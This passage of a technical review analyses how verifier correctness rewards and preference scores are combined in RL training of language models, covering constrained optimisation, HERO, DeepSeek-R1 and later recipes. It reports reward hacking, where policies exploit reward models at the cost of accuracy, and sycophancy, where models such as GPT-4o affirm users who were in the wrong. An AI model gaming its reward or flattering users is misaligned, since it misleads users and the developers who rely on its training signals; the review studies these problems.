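Accuracy is the average over eight maths benchmarks. The best competing method reached 54.2% with the smaller model and 64.2% with the larger one. In a separate test with the smaller model, leaving correctness out of the sorting lowered accuracy from 47.1% to 45.7%. Leaving out length changed accuracy by 0.1 points and made answers about 5% longer.

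These gains are weak evidence about presentation. Niu and colleagues trained their reward model on rankings that placed every verified right answer above every wrong one, so the model's own rankings also reflect correctness. Length was the only feature of presentation they measured.

### A minimum rate of correct answers

Constrained optimisation sets a floor for correctness and raises the preference score as far as the floor allows. If $\kappa$ is the minimum share of answers that must pass, the problem is

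$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[s(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \ge \kappa$$

The usual approach introduces a multiplier $\lambda$ and solves the Lagrangian form:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}[s(x,y)] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - \kappa\big)$$

Training alternates between two updates. The policy learns from the reward $s + \lambda c$, and the trainer then adjusts the multiplier:

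$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\kappa - \hat{c})\big)$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the share of recent answers that passed and $\eta$ is a step size. If too few pass, $\lambda$ rises and correctness counts for more. If the policy exceeds the floor, $\lambda$ falls and preference counts for more.

At any moment, then, the policy is training on a plain weighted sum, whose weight $\lambda$ is adjusted automatically during training. In the example, A's reward is $2 + \lambda$ and C's is 6, so the right answer scores higher only while $\lambda$ is above 4. If the policy is comfortably above the floor, $\lambda$ can drop below 4, and the policy can learn to prefer the polished wrong answer on this prompt. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains that the Lagrangian method guarantees the constraint only on average, and that enforcing it on each answer would require a worst-case constraint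 that makes optimisation brittle.

Safe RLHF applied this approach to helpfulness and harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes its objective as maximising the score from a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons, minus a KL penalty, while keeping the expected score from a second model, trained on harmfulness comparisons, below a limit. Both scores therefore came from models trained on preference labels, not from a verifier.

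Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) used constraints to prevent over-optimisation of a reward model. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), they first trained policies without a KL penalty and compared the reward model's score with a more trusted "gold" score. The comparison showed them the value at which to stop raising the reward. A developer could cap a presentation score in the same way.

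As with any sum of scores under GRPO, the spread of each score changes its effective weight. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that this complicates the method, because raising one multiplier changes the standard deviation of the total, which rescales every other term. They therefore standardise each score before applying the multipliers, as GDPO does.

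Girgis and colleagues tested standardising first in a small grid world, a driving simulation and a maths task. In the grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while keeping its rates of stepping on lava and running low on battery to 1%. They report that standardising first met the constraints more reliably across the three settings, with task performance as good or better.

A floor also has to allow for the checker's mistakes. If the checker recognises 86% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, even a policy that is always right scores only 86%. With a floor of 90%, $\lambda$ would keep rising until the policy switched to notation the checker recognises.

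### HERO

Tao and colleagues developed the most thoroughly tested design that gives a verifier priority over a reward model. Their method, Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization (HERO), puts passed and failed answers in separate bands and lets the reward model decide an answer's place within its band. With $s$ for the reward model's score, the reward is

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the answer fails} \\[2ex] (1-\beta) + 2\beta\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

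The minimum and maximum are taken separately over the passed and failed answers to each prompt, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Failed answers get values between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and passed answers get values between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. These ranges can't overlap if $\alpha + \beta < 1$.

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, answers A to D get 0.9, 1.1, 0.1 and −0.1. C had the highest preference score, but this only moves it to the top of the lower band. The GRPO advantages are 0.78, 1.18, −0.78 and −1.18.

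The experiments covered only maths. The verifier was a rule-based answer checker, and the reward model was AceMath-7B-RM, which estimates whether a solution is correct. The main policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, was trained first on 2,000 of its own correct solutions and then on 2,000 problems, with eight answers to each. The table gives averages over four benchmarks with easily checked answers and two with answers that rule-based checkers often misjudge. For those two, GPT-4o graded the answers against reference answers.

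| Training problems | Reward | Easy to verify | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | – | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to verify | Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| | Verifier only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Reward model only | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| | Verifier only | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | Reward model only | 55.1 | 54.0 |
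| | Verifier only | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

HERO had the best average in every setting, but its lead varied a lot. Its largest lead over the better of the two baselines was 9.2 points. This was over the verifier alone, on hard-to-verify tests after training on easy-to-verify problems. A better verifier would have closed much of that gap. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replaced the rules as the judge of answers, without a reward model, the same policy scored 62.5 on those tests.

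The second policy, OctoThinker-8B, gained less. After training on easy-to-verify problems, HERO scored 40.1 and 32.6, compared with 37.6 and 30.3 for the verifier alone. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-verify tests, HERO scored below both baselines.

The paper also contains a likely copying error. The reward-model baseline has identical scores on all four easy-to-verify benchmarks for two different training sets.

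### Which parts of HERO mattered?

Tao and colleagues tested variations of the design on Qwen3-4B-Base, again training on easy-to-verify problems. In these tests, the hard-to-verify score comes only from HardVerify-Math, where the full method scored 73.2.

| Variant | Easy to verify | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$ | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| Wider bands, 0.1 | 60.3 | 69.8 |
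| Wider bands, 0.2 | 59.4 | 68.6 |
| Reward model ranks only failed answers | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Reward model ranks only passed answers | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Reward model ranks neither | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Reward model with 72 billion parameters | 62.8 | 71.4 |
| No per-prompt weight | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Best of three weighted sums, no bands | 58.7 | 61.4 |

Narrow bands worked best here, and with the mixed training set, a width of 0.1 did better than 0.05 or 0.2. Using a reward model ten times larger made no clear difference. The weighted sums did little or no better than the verifier alone, even when correctness had 90% of the nominal weight. The reward model's scores can vary by many points, so if the trainer didn't rescale them, a weight of 10% would still have given them a large influence.

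Scores for failed answers helped more than scores for passed ones. A reward model trained on correctness can score nearly right solutions above hopeless ones among these failed answers, and it can give high scores to some correct solutions that the checker rejected.

The per-prompt weight is harder to interpret. HERO multiplies the reward of every answer to a prompt by

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma_u - \bar\sigma)}}$$

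where $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for that prompt and $\bar\sigma$ is its running average. The aim is to learn more from prompts on which the scores differ widely. But every answer in a GRPO group has the same $w$, so the weight cancels:

$$\frac{w\,\hat{r}_i - \operatorname{mean}(w\,\hat{r})}{\operatorname{std}(w\,\hat{r})} = \frac{\hat{r}_i - \operatorname{mean}(\hat{r})}{\operatorname{std}(\hat{r})}$$

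In standard GRPO the weight therefore has no effect. It would matter in the variants Niu and colleagues mention, which don't divide by the standard deviation, or if the trainer applied it after computing the advantages. The HERO paper doesn't say that its training did either. If the training used the standard formula, the reported gain of 3.8 points on HardVerify-Math, about ten of the 250 problems, must come from chance variation between runs. Several of the other differences in the table are no larger.

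### When every answer fails

*GRRM* (2026), a study of machine translation, points out that GRPO reinforces any answer that beats its group's average, regardless of the answer's absolute quality. This becomes a problem when a whole group fails, which is common on difficult prompts. If a policy has a 10% chance of passing on each attempt, all the answers in a group of eight will fail 43% of the time.

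Suppose answers A to D are all wrong and keep their preference scores. The table shows the advantages each design would produce with standard GRPO.

| Answer | Preference score | Gate | RLRR | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | −0.51 | −0.73 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.73 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0.001 | 1.21 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −1.35 | −1.21 |

The gate gives no update because all four rewards are zero. HERO's formula strongly reinforces C, and narrowing the band would not prevent this because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards. RLRR's clipping prevents almost all direct reinforcement of wrong answers, but making A and D less likely still shifts some probability to other answers, including B and C.

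A Lagrangian constraint doesn't solve the problem either. All four answers have the same correctness score, so there is no difference for $\lambda$ to amplify, and preference determines the update however large $\lambda$ becomes. In Girgis and colleagues' version, the weights add up to one, so increasing $\lambda$ at least reduces the influence of preference.

Wrong answers can still earn reward if some reward terms remain outside the correctness gate. *StructReward*'s format term is worth only 0.10, but in a group where every answer is wrong, it would be the only source of differences in reward, and GRPO would scale those differences up to the same range as differences in correctness.

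HERO deliberately learns from groups in which every answer fails, which makes sense with its reward model, AceMath. In a sample of training groups, the median chance that AceMath scored a passing answer above a failing one was 92%, and the mean was 79%. In 13.7% of groups, however, AceMath did little better than guessing.

A model can also learn to exploit the reward model's score. When Tao and colleagues trained a model on hard-to-verify problems using only this score, its average rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost to zero by step 150. When every answer in a group fails the correctness check, HERO's reward is a rescaled version of the same score. HERO's run on hard-to-verify problems still ended with reasonable accuracy, perhaps because other groups contained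 answers that passed.

A presentation score would be a worse guide, because clarity and tone carry little information about which wrong answer is closest to being right. With such a score, HERO's formula would train the policy to present its errors well. Setting $\alpha = 0$ prevents this by giving every failed answer zero. Only passed answers then compete on presentation, and HERO becomes a gate. The four original answers would receive 0.9, 1.1, 0 and 0.

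This change drops the part of HERO that helped most. Ranking only the failed answers raised the HardVerify-Math score by 6.2 points, while ranking only the passed ones raised it by 3.0. Both gains came from a score for mathematical correctness. HERO's results therefore support putting a verifier first, but they don't show that using a presentation score to rank the passed answers would make answers clearer or leave accuracy unchanged. Tao and colleagues say they don't claim to have solved open-ended generation.

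### Right answers that fail the check

With a gate, a right answer that the checker rejects gets the same reward as a wrong one. If the checker wrongly fails B, the gated rewards become 2, 0, 0 and 0, and B's advantage falls from 1.59 to −0.58, the same as C's and D's. Under the plain sum, B's advantage would still be 0.65, but C's would be the highest.

HERO's bands reduce the penalty only slightly. B moves to the lower band with a reward of 0.06 and an advantage of −0.46. Even a perfect score from the reward model couldn't lift it above an answer that passed. HERO can clearly reinforce a wrongly rejected answer only when all or nearly all of its group fails, and only if the score reflects that the answer is right.

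The share of rejected answers that are right depends on the checker and the policy. Suppose a policy is right 30% of the time and the checker accepts no wrong answers. If the checker accepts 86% of right answers, as rule-based checkers did on ordinary maths problems, about 6% of the rejected answers are right. If it accepts 68%, as the best rule-based checker did on hard-to-verify problems, about 12% are. In both cases most rejected answers are wrong, so rewarding them for presentation would mainly reinforce errors.

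False rejections also affect which style the policy learns. If the checker can't match "3 hours" with a reference answer of "180 minutes", the gate withholds the presentation reward from "3 hours", even though a reader may find it clearer. The policy therefore learns the clearest style that the checker can parse.

A second verifier for rejected answers, such as the small language model that Huang and colleagues used, addresses the cause directly, although a policy may learn to exploit it. HERO's formula also allows a different score in each band. A reward model trained on correctness could rank the answers that failed the check, while a presentation score ranked those that passed. Tao and colleagues did not test this combination, and a policy could still exploit the correctness score whenever every answer in a group failed.

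## How have released models mixed the two signals?

Developers of released models have mostly kept the two scores apart. They use a verifier for prompts with checkable answers and a reward model for the rest, and they often train on the two groups at different times. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-documented early case. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025, revised January 2026) gives the reward formulas, the instructions for the preference judge and test results for each stage of training.

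### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from DeepSeek-V3-Base without any preference signal. It used GRPO with two programmed rewards of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between set tags. DeepSeek ruled out learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model did poorly at writing and open-ended questions.

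To build R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and worked in four stages:

1. Supervised training on thousands of readable worked solutions produced a checkpoint called Dev1.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with programmed rewards, turned Dev1 into Dev2.
3. DeepSeek had the model from stage 2 write new solutions and added examples of writing, translation and factual answers. Supervised training of the base model on about 800,000 of these examples produced Dev3.
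4. A second round of reinforcement learning, which added preference rewards, turned Dev3 into R1.

DeepSeek did much of the work on presentation in the supervised data. For the first stage, it sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format, and had its chat model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them. DeepSeek-V3 was told to make each solution clear and concise without adding reasoning steps or conclusions, much as Kim and Lee's translator later rewrote a frozen solver's work. For the third stage, DeepSeek kept only correct solutions and threw out reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. The selection worked as a gate, since an example had to pass both a correctness check and a presentation check to enter the training data.

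DeepSeek also chose to have the model reason in the first person, because users tend to find that more engaging. The company acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

### A sum that routes prompts

For the last stage, DeepSeek writes the reward as

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

This looks like the plain sum that caused trouble in earlier experiments, but each prompt receives only one of the first two terms. Written out by type of prompt, the reward is

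$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{language}} + R_{\text{format}} + \begin{cases} R_{\text{accuracy}} & \text{if } x \text{ is a reasoning prompt} \\ R_{\text{helpful}} & \text{if } x \text{ is a general prompt} \\ R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if } x \text{ is a safety prompt} \end{cases}$$

A program computes the accuracy reward, and two separate reward models supply the helpfulness and safety scores.

Routing avoids the problem of effective weight. A polished wrong answer to a maths problem gets no reward from the helpfulness model. GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so multiplying every helpfulness score by ten would not change any advantage on a maths prompt. The balance between the two signals depends instead on how many prompts of each kind the trainer includes.

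The drawback is that each prompt gets only part of the feedback. R1 gets no preference score for how well it explains its maths. On a general prompt, a false statement lowers the reward only if the helpfulness model detects it.

The language reward is the exception, because DeepSeek adds it to the correctness reward on the same answer. A program calculates it as the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the target language, so it measures one feature of presentation. On a maths problem the correctness reward is 0 or 1, and the language reward lies between 0 and 1. Leaving aside the format reward, a right answer with 80% of its words in the target language gets 1.8, while a wrong one with 100% gets 1.0. If their format rewards are equal, a wrong answer can at best tie with a right one, and only when the wrong one is entirely in the target language and the right one has no words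 in it. Correctness therefore gets priority without a gate, although the language reward still determines the update when every answer in a group is right or every one is wrong.

DeepSeek tested its language-consistency reward by training a seven-billion-parameter model with and without it. The reward kept the model's language consistent throughout training, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages more and more. With the reward, maths results were about the same and coding results were slightly worse. This is a rare direct measurement of how much a presentation reward reduces correctness. The reduction was small, but the test covered only one small model and a feature that a program can count.

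### What the helpfulness score measured

DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, ranked the answers used to train R1's helpfulness model. It compared two candidate answers to each prompt on a five-point scale, from one being significantly better to the other being significantly better. It rated every pair four times with the answers in random order, to offset any tendency to favour the first. DeepSeek averaged the four ratings, dropped pairs with too small a difference, and kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length overall. This left 66,000 pairs, none of them about reasoning problems.

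The judge's instructions show that the resulting score covered content as well as presentation. The judge had to write its own answer first, then find and correct any mistakes in the two candidates. Next it had to consider whether the answers were helpful, relevant and concise, with "helpful" defined to include responding correctly. Finally it had to look for missing information. R1's preference reward was therefore a model's overall judgement of an answer, and it could detect only the errors it had learned to detect from DeepSeek-V3.

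During training, the helpfulness model scored only the final summary that follows the reasoning, because DeepSeek wanted to judge what the user would find useful while interfering as little as possible with how the model reasons. The safety model scored both the reasoning and the summary. DeepSeek had trained it on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, not on comparisons between answers.

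### Why preference training lasted only 400 steps

The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added the general prompts and preference rewards only for the final 400. The general dataset contained 66,000 prompts. If each step still covered 32 prompts, as in the first round of reinforcement learning, those 400 steps used at most 12,800 prompts with a preference reward.

DeepSeek kept this phase short because it had found that longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. As evidence, it shows a training curve where the helpfulness reward keeps rising while performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, declines. DeepSeek attributes this to systematic biases in the reward model, which lead the policy to write answers that score well but aren't what people want.

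The curve does not establish that the policy exploited the reward model. In R1's pipeline the helpfulness model scored only general prompts, so writing worse programs could not have raised the reward. The updates that raised the helpfulness score may also have changed parameters the model needs for programming, which would make the decline a side effect. To show exploitation, DeepSeek would need evidence that people liked the high-scoring general answers less, and its account of the problem includes no such test. Either way, the curve shows a limit of routing, which separates the rewards but lets both change the same parameters.

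### What the last stage changed

DeepSeek reports test results for every checkpoint, including these:

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (difficult requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
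| SimpleQA (facts, English) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 66.4 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |

Between Dev3 and R1, the scores on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard rose by 25.5 and 16.7 points, and AIME accuracy rose by 1.7 points. These results don't establish that preference training made the answers more appealing without making them less correct, because the first 1,300 steps of the same stage used no preference rewards. Those steps probably explain why the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, a large gain that DeepSeek includes among the "marginal improvements" in its summary. The later preference steps could still have reduced programming skill. Checking this would require results from a checkpoint at step 1,300, which the table does not include.

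The second stage, which trained on reasoning tasks without any preference reward, raised the AlpacaEval score by 5.7 points and lowered the ArenaHard score by 3.8. Programmed rewards alone are therefore unlikely to explain the final jump on both tests, though this evidence is indirect.

The jump is harder to interpret because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the preference pairs using ArenaHard's own prompt format, so the reward model learned to predict verdicts much like the ones that decide the ArenaHard score. The test used a different judge, GPT-4 Turbo, which reduces the overlap but does not remove it. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the AlpacaEval answers, and in both tests it scored only the final summary, the same part of the answer that the helpfulness model had scored.

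On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place in Chatbot Arena's ranking of models by user votes, in the version that adjusts for style features such as length and formatting. Users evidently liked it for more than its layout. But without a similar ranking for Dev3, the votes can't show how much the preference reward contributed to R1's popularity.

Scores on short factual questions rose 5.2 points in English and fell 3.2 in Chinese. The safety reward may have contributed to the drop by making the model decline more questions, but this stage changed too many things at once to tell.

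Supervised examples raised the AlpacaEval score about as much as the last training stage did. Dev1, trained on only a few thousand rewritten solutions, scored 25.4 points higher than R1-Zero on AlpacaEval. Its AIME accuracy was 18.9 points lower, and another round of reinforcement learning recovered most of that difference.

### Four later recipes

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes routing that predates R1, in which rules scored questions with checkable answers and a reward model scored the rest. If a free-form question had a reference answer, the reward model judged whether the response matched it. If there was no reference, as in creative writing, it judged the response without one. The same reward model therefore acted as a verifier on some prompts and as a preference judge on others.

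Later developers kept the split but changed the judges and the order of training. The table summarises the recipes in *Olmo 3* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *GLM-5* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The training order for Olmo 3 comes from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to train it.

| Model | Checkable tasks | Chat and other open-ended tasks | Order after supervised training |
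|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Verifiers | Preference pairs, trained with DPO | Preferences, then verifiers |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Verifiers for many kinds of task | RLHF | Verifiers, then software engineering, then RLHF |
| GLM-5 | Pass-or-fail results from checkers or judge models | Rules and two kinds of reward model | Reasoning, then agent tasks, then general tasks, then distillation |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rule-based verifiers and test cases | A language model that judges against rubrics | Separate specialists, then distillation |

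### Which signal comes last?

Training on one signal can undo what another has taught, so the order matters. Both versions of Olmo 3, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly, finish training with verifiers. This protects the checkable skills, but the policy may drift towards an unattractive style, which a verifier would not penalise. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super finishes with RLHF to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. The smaller *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used the same order. The risk of this order is that preference training weakens reasoning, as DeepSeek observed.

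The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar sequence for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Alibaba first trained reasoning, using GRPO on only 3,995 problems that had verifiers. In 170 steps, this raised the largest model's AIME score from 70.1 to 85.1. A supervised stage then taught the model to answer without reasoning when asked, and a final round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, each with its own scoring criteria.

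NVIDIA saw a loss like the one DeepSeek describes when it trained *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). In the RLHF stage, a language model compared every pair of answers to a prompt, and only answers of high enough quality could earn a bonus for conciseness. Training on answers both with and without visible reasoning slightly improved some benchmark scores, but instruction following, which scripts can partly check, deteriorated so much that the model could not fully regain what it had learned earlier from verifiers. NVIDIA therefore limited RLHF to answers with reasoning.

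*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) also argues against splitting training into many stages. It reports that training on all tasks simultaneously was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than NVIDIA's earlier staged approach. In Nano and Super, the simultaneous training covered tasks with verifiable rewards, and a separate RLHF stage for preferences still followed. The result therefore supports mixing maths with code and tool use, but provides little evidence about mixing correctness with preference.

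*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) goes further by putting chat, safety and instruction following into the same reinforcement-learning stage as maths and code. NVIDIA calls the whole stage RLVR. No program can verify most chat answers as a test suite verifies code, so some of these rewards presumably come from a judge. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (NVIDIA, October 2026) reverses the order used for Super by running RLHF before training on tool use and software engineering. Bolt is a smaller vision-language model for local use, so the reversal may reflect its purpose more than a discovery about the best order.

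### Merging specialists by distillation

GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 both end with distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate one or more teachers. The developers of GLM-5 adopted it because training for one objective after another can gradually erode earlier skills. Their teachers are the final checkpoints of the earlier stages. The student writes an answer to a prompt from one teacher's training set, and each token $y_t$ of that answer gets the advantage

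$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. The advantage is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does. No verifier or reward model takes part. A maths prompt calls on the teacher from the reasoning stage and a chat prompt on the one from the general stage, so the prompts are again routed, this time between teachers.

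DeepSeek-V4 replaces the mixed round of reinforcement learning, which R1 had used, with distillation. DeepSeek trains a specialist for each domain with GRPO and that domain's own rewards. It then distils more than ten specialists $\pi_{E_i}$ into one student by minimising

$$\sum_{i} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

on text the student has written. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's word probabilities are from the specialist's, and $w_i$ reflects that specialist's importance. The developer still has to choose weights, but every term is now in the same unit, unlike a sum of test results and reward-model scores.

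DeepSeek says that this method avoids the loss of performance often seen with mixed reinforcement learning, but its description of the pipeline includes no direct comparison. The student also learns a specialist's faults along with its skills, so if a specialist has learned to exploit its judge, the student will learn to write the same kind of answer.

### Judges instead of a single preference score

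The preference signal has changed since R1. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek-V4 uses the policy itself to evaluate each answer, guided by rubrics, instead of a conventional reward model that outputs one number. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek reports robust scores from only a small set of human annotations. Training the judge directly may guard against the leniency that Dash and colleagues saw when a policy graded its own answers, but DeepSeek's account of the method doesn't include measurements of the judge's accuracy.

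GLM-5's general stage combines three kinds of reward because each has a different weakness. Rules are precise but cover little. Outcome reward models give steady scores, but a policy can exploit their reliance on superficial patterns. Language models that write out an evaluation are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more.

GLM-5's developers also come close to endorsing putting correctness first. They treat basic correctness as a prerequisite because an answer with factual errors can mislead a user however polished it is. Empathy, natural style and the quality expected of a particular task come after that. Their description of this stage gives no reward formula, so readers can't tell whether a gate enforces this priority or it is only an aim. They also count fluent language as part of basic correctness, while other developers would count it as presentation.

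For style, the GLM-5 team added answers by expert human writers because they had noticed that training only on model-written answers tends to produce verbose, formulaic prose. Damani and colleagues' discriminator uses demonstrations for the same reason, but the GLM-5 team does not specify how the human answers enter the reward.

Some recipes apply several signals to one answer. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes combining programmed rules, a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques to teach the model to follow complex instructions. In a run on this task alone, scores on a separate instruction-following benchmark rose with the reward, so there was no sign of reward hacking. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a way of training models for multi-step tasks in which a router sends each attempt to programmed rules, a rubric or both, depending on the task's labels. Each signal is either 0 or 1,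 which keeps the scales compatible, and a language model takes over if a rule fails to run.

A developer can also leave preferences out of reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training only on prompts whose answers a program can check unambiguously, to avoid a reward model whose noise could dominate the updates. This is reasonable for a model with a narrow range of tasks, but a general assistant also has to answer prompts that such a dataset excludes.

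### What the ablations compare

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) gives the most specific numbers on reward design. Its developers route prompts much as DeepSeek did for R1, using verifiers for checkable tasks and, for the rest, a language model that compares each answer with a fixed reference. They tested changes to each type of reward separately on an internal model. On science and maths questions, replacing a rule-based answer checker with model-based verifiers improved results by 2.0% on average over 450 training steps. On open-ended tasks, adding a component called MetaRM to the comparison model improved every benchmark by 0.5 to 3% over 200 steps.

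The Olmo 3 team also trained its base model with random rewards and saw no gain on the benchmarks. The gains with real verifiers are therefore unlikely to come from memorised test answers that any reinforcement learning would bring out.

These experiments show that better verifiers and judges help, and that a verifier's signal contributes to the results, but none compares routing with a sum or a gate on the same prompts. Routing may have become common because it works better, or because it is simpler and doesn't require developers to put two scores on one scale.

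*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds signs that Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all used rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation. It adds that developers have often only partly documented these practices, even though each of the four models has a published technical report.

Outsiders know less about closed models. Readers of OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o rollback can't tell whether the company adds its several reward scores together for each answer, uses different rewards for different prompts, or gives correctness priority. The study of o3's capabilities-only run doesn't show how or when preferences entered o3's training. Anyone can read the instructions for R1's judge and see that they overlap with a benchmark, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about GPT-4o's rewards for outsiders to check for a similar overlap.

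## What happens where no verifier exists?

Where no verifier exists, a preference score usually has to measure an answer's content as well as its presentation. Personal advice is a common case, and it is difficult because people tend to like advice that takes their side.

### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms a user's actions, views or self-image more than it should. A fact check can catch a model that agrees that Nice is the capital of France, but not one that tells a remorseful user she did what was right for her.

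The researchers gave three sets of prompts to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. A language model then judged whether each answer explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Prompts | Number | Affirmed by people | Affirmed by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% more than people |
| Reddit posts whose author the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
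| Statements describing harmful or dishonest actions | 6,560 | – | 47% |

The study's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, since it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a ratio would be undefined for the Reddit posts, where the human rate is zero. If so, the models affirmed the user in roughly 87% of the general advice cases. The rates exclude the majority of answers, which took no explicit side. The median model took a side on only 885 of the general requests and 1,432 of the harmful statements.

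The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, describes one of the Reddit cases. A visitor to a park with no bins had hung his rubbish on a tree and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human reply explained that parks omit bins so that visitors take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told him he had done nothing wrong, praised his intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

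Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined being the person at fault in a written scenario and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical model. The table compares the sycophantic condition with the critical one.

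| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% | +0.64 |
| Scenarios, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% | +0.90 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% | +0.46 |

People rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted their source more and were more willing to return to it. They often described the sycophantic models as objective or fair. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation.

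The first experiment also tested tone separately from content. A warm, informal style had no significant effect on how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends or how highly they rated the reply. These depended on whether the reply took their side. A developer who removed warmth, length and formatting from a preference score would therefore still leave in the bias towards replies that take the user's side.

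The study compared approval with disapproval, so it does not show how people would rate a reply that weighed both sides. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval. The verdicts against the Reddit posters also reflect the norms of one online community, although the results held when the researchers used paid raters instead.

### Why nothing offsets the preference

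For a request such as the one about the park, there is little or nothing to fact-check, so every answer gets the same correctness score. That score cancels out of the GRPO advantage, as it does when every answer in a group is wrong, and the preference score alone determines the update. Gates and HERO's bands can't separate the answers either, and routing sends the prompt to the preference model.

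A small preference for affirmation is enough to affect training. Suppose a reward model has learned the 0.46-point difference from the live chats, and half the answers in a group affirm the user. If the answers differ in no other way, the affirming ones get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Real answers also differ in many other ways. If those differences have a standard deviation of one point and are unrelated to affirmation, the correlation between affirmation and advantage falls to about 0.22. The effect still accumulates, because the preference for affirmation recurs across thousands of prompts while the other differences vary from prompt to prompt.

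A KL penalty offers little protection, because it only keeps the policy close to the original model, which may already be sycophantic.

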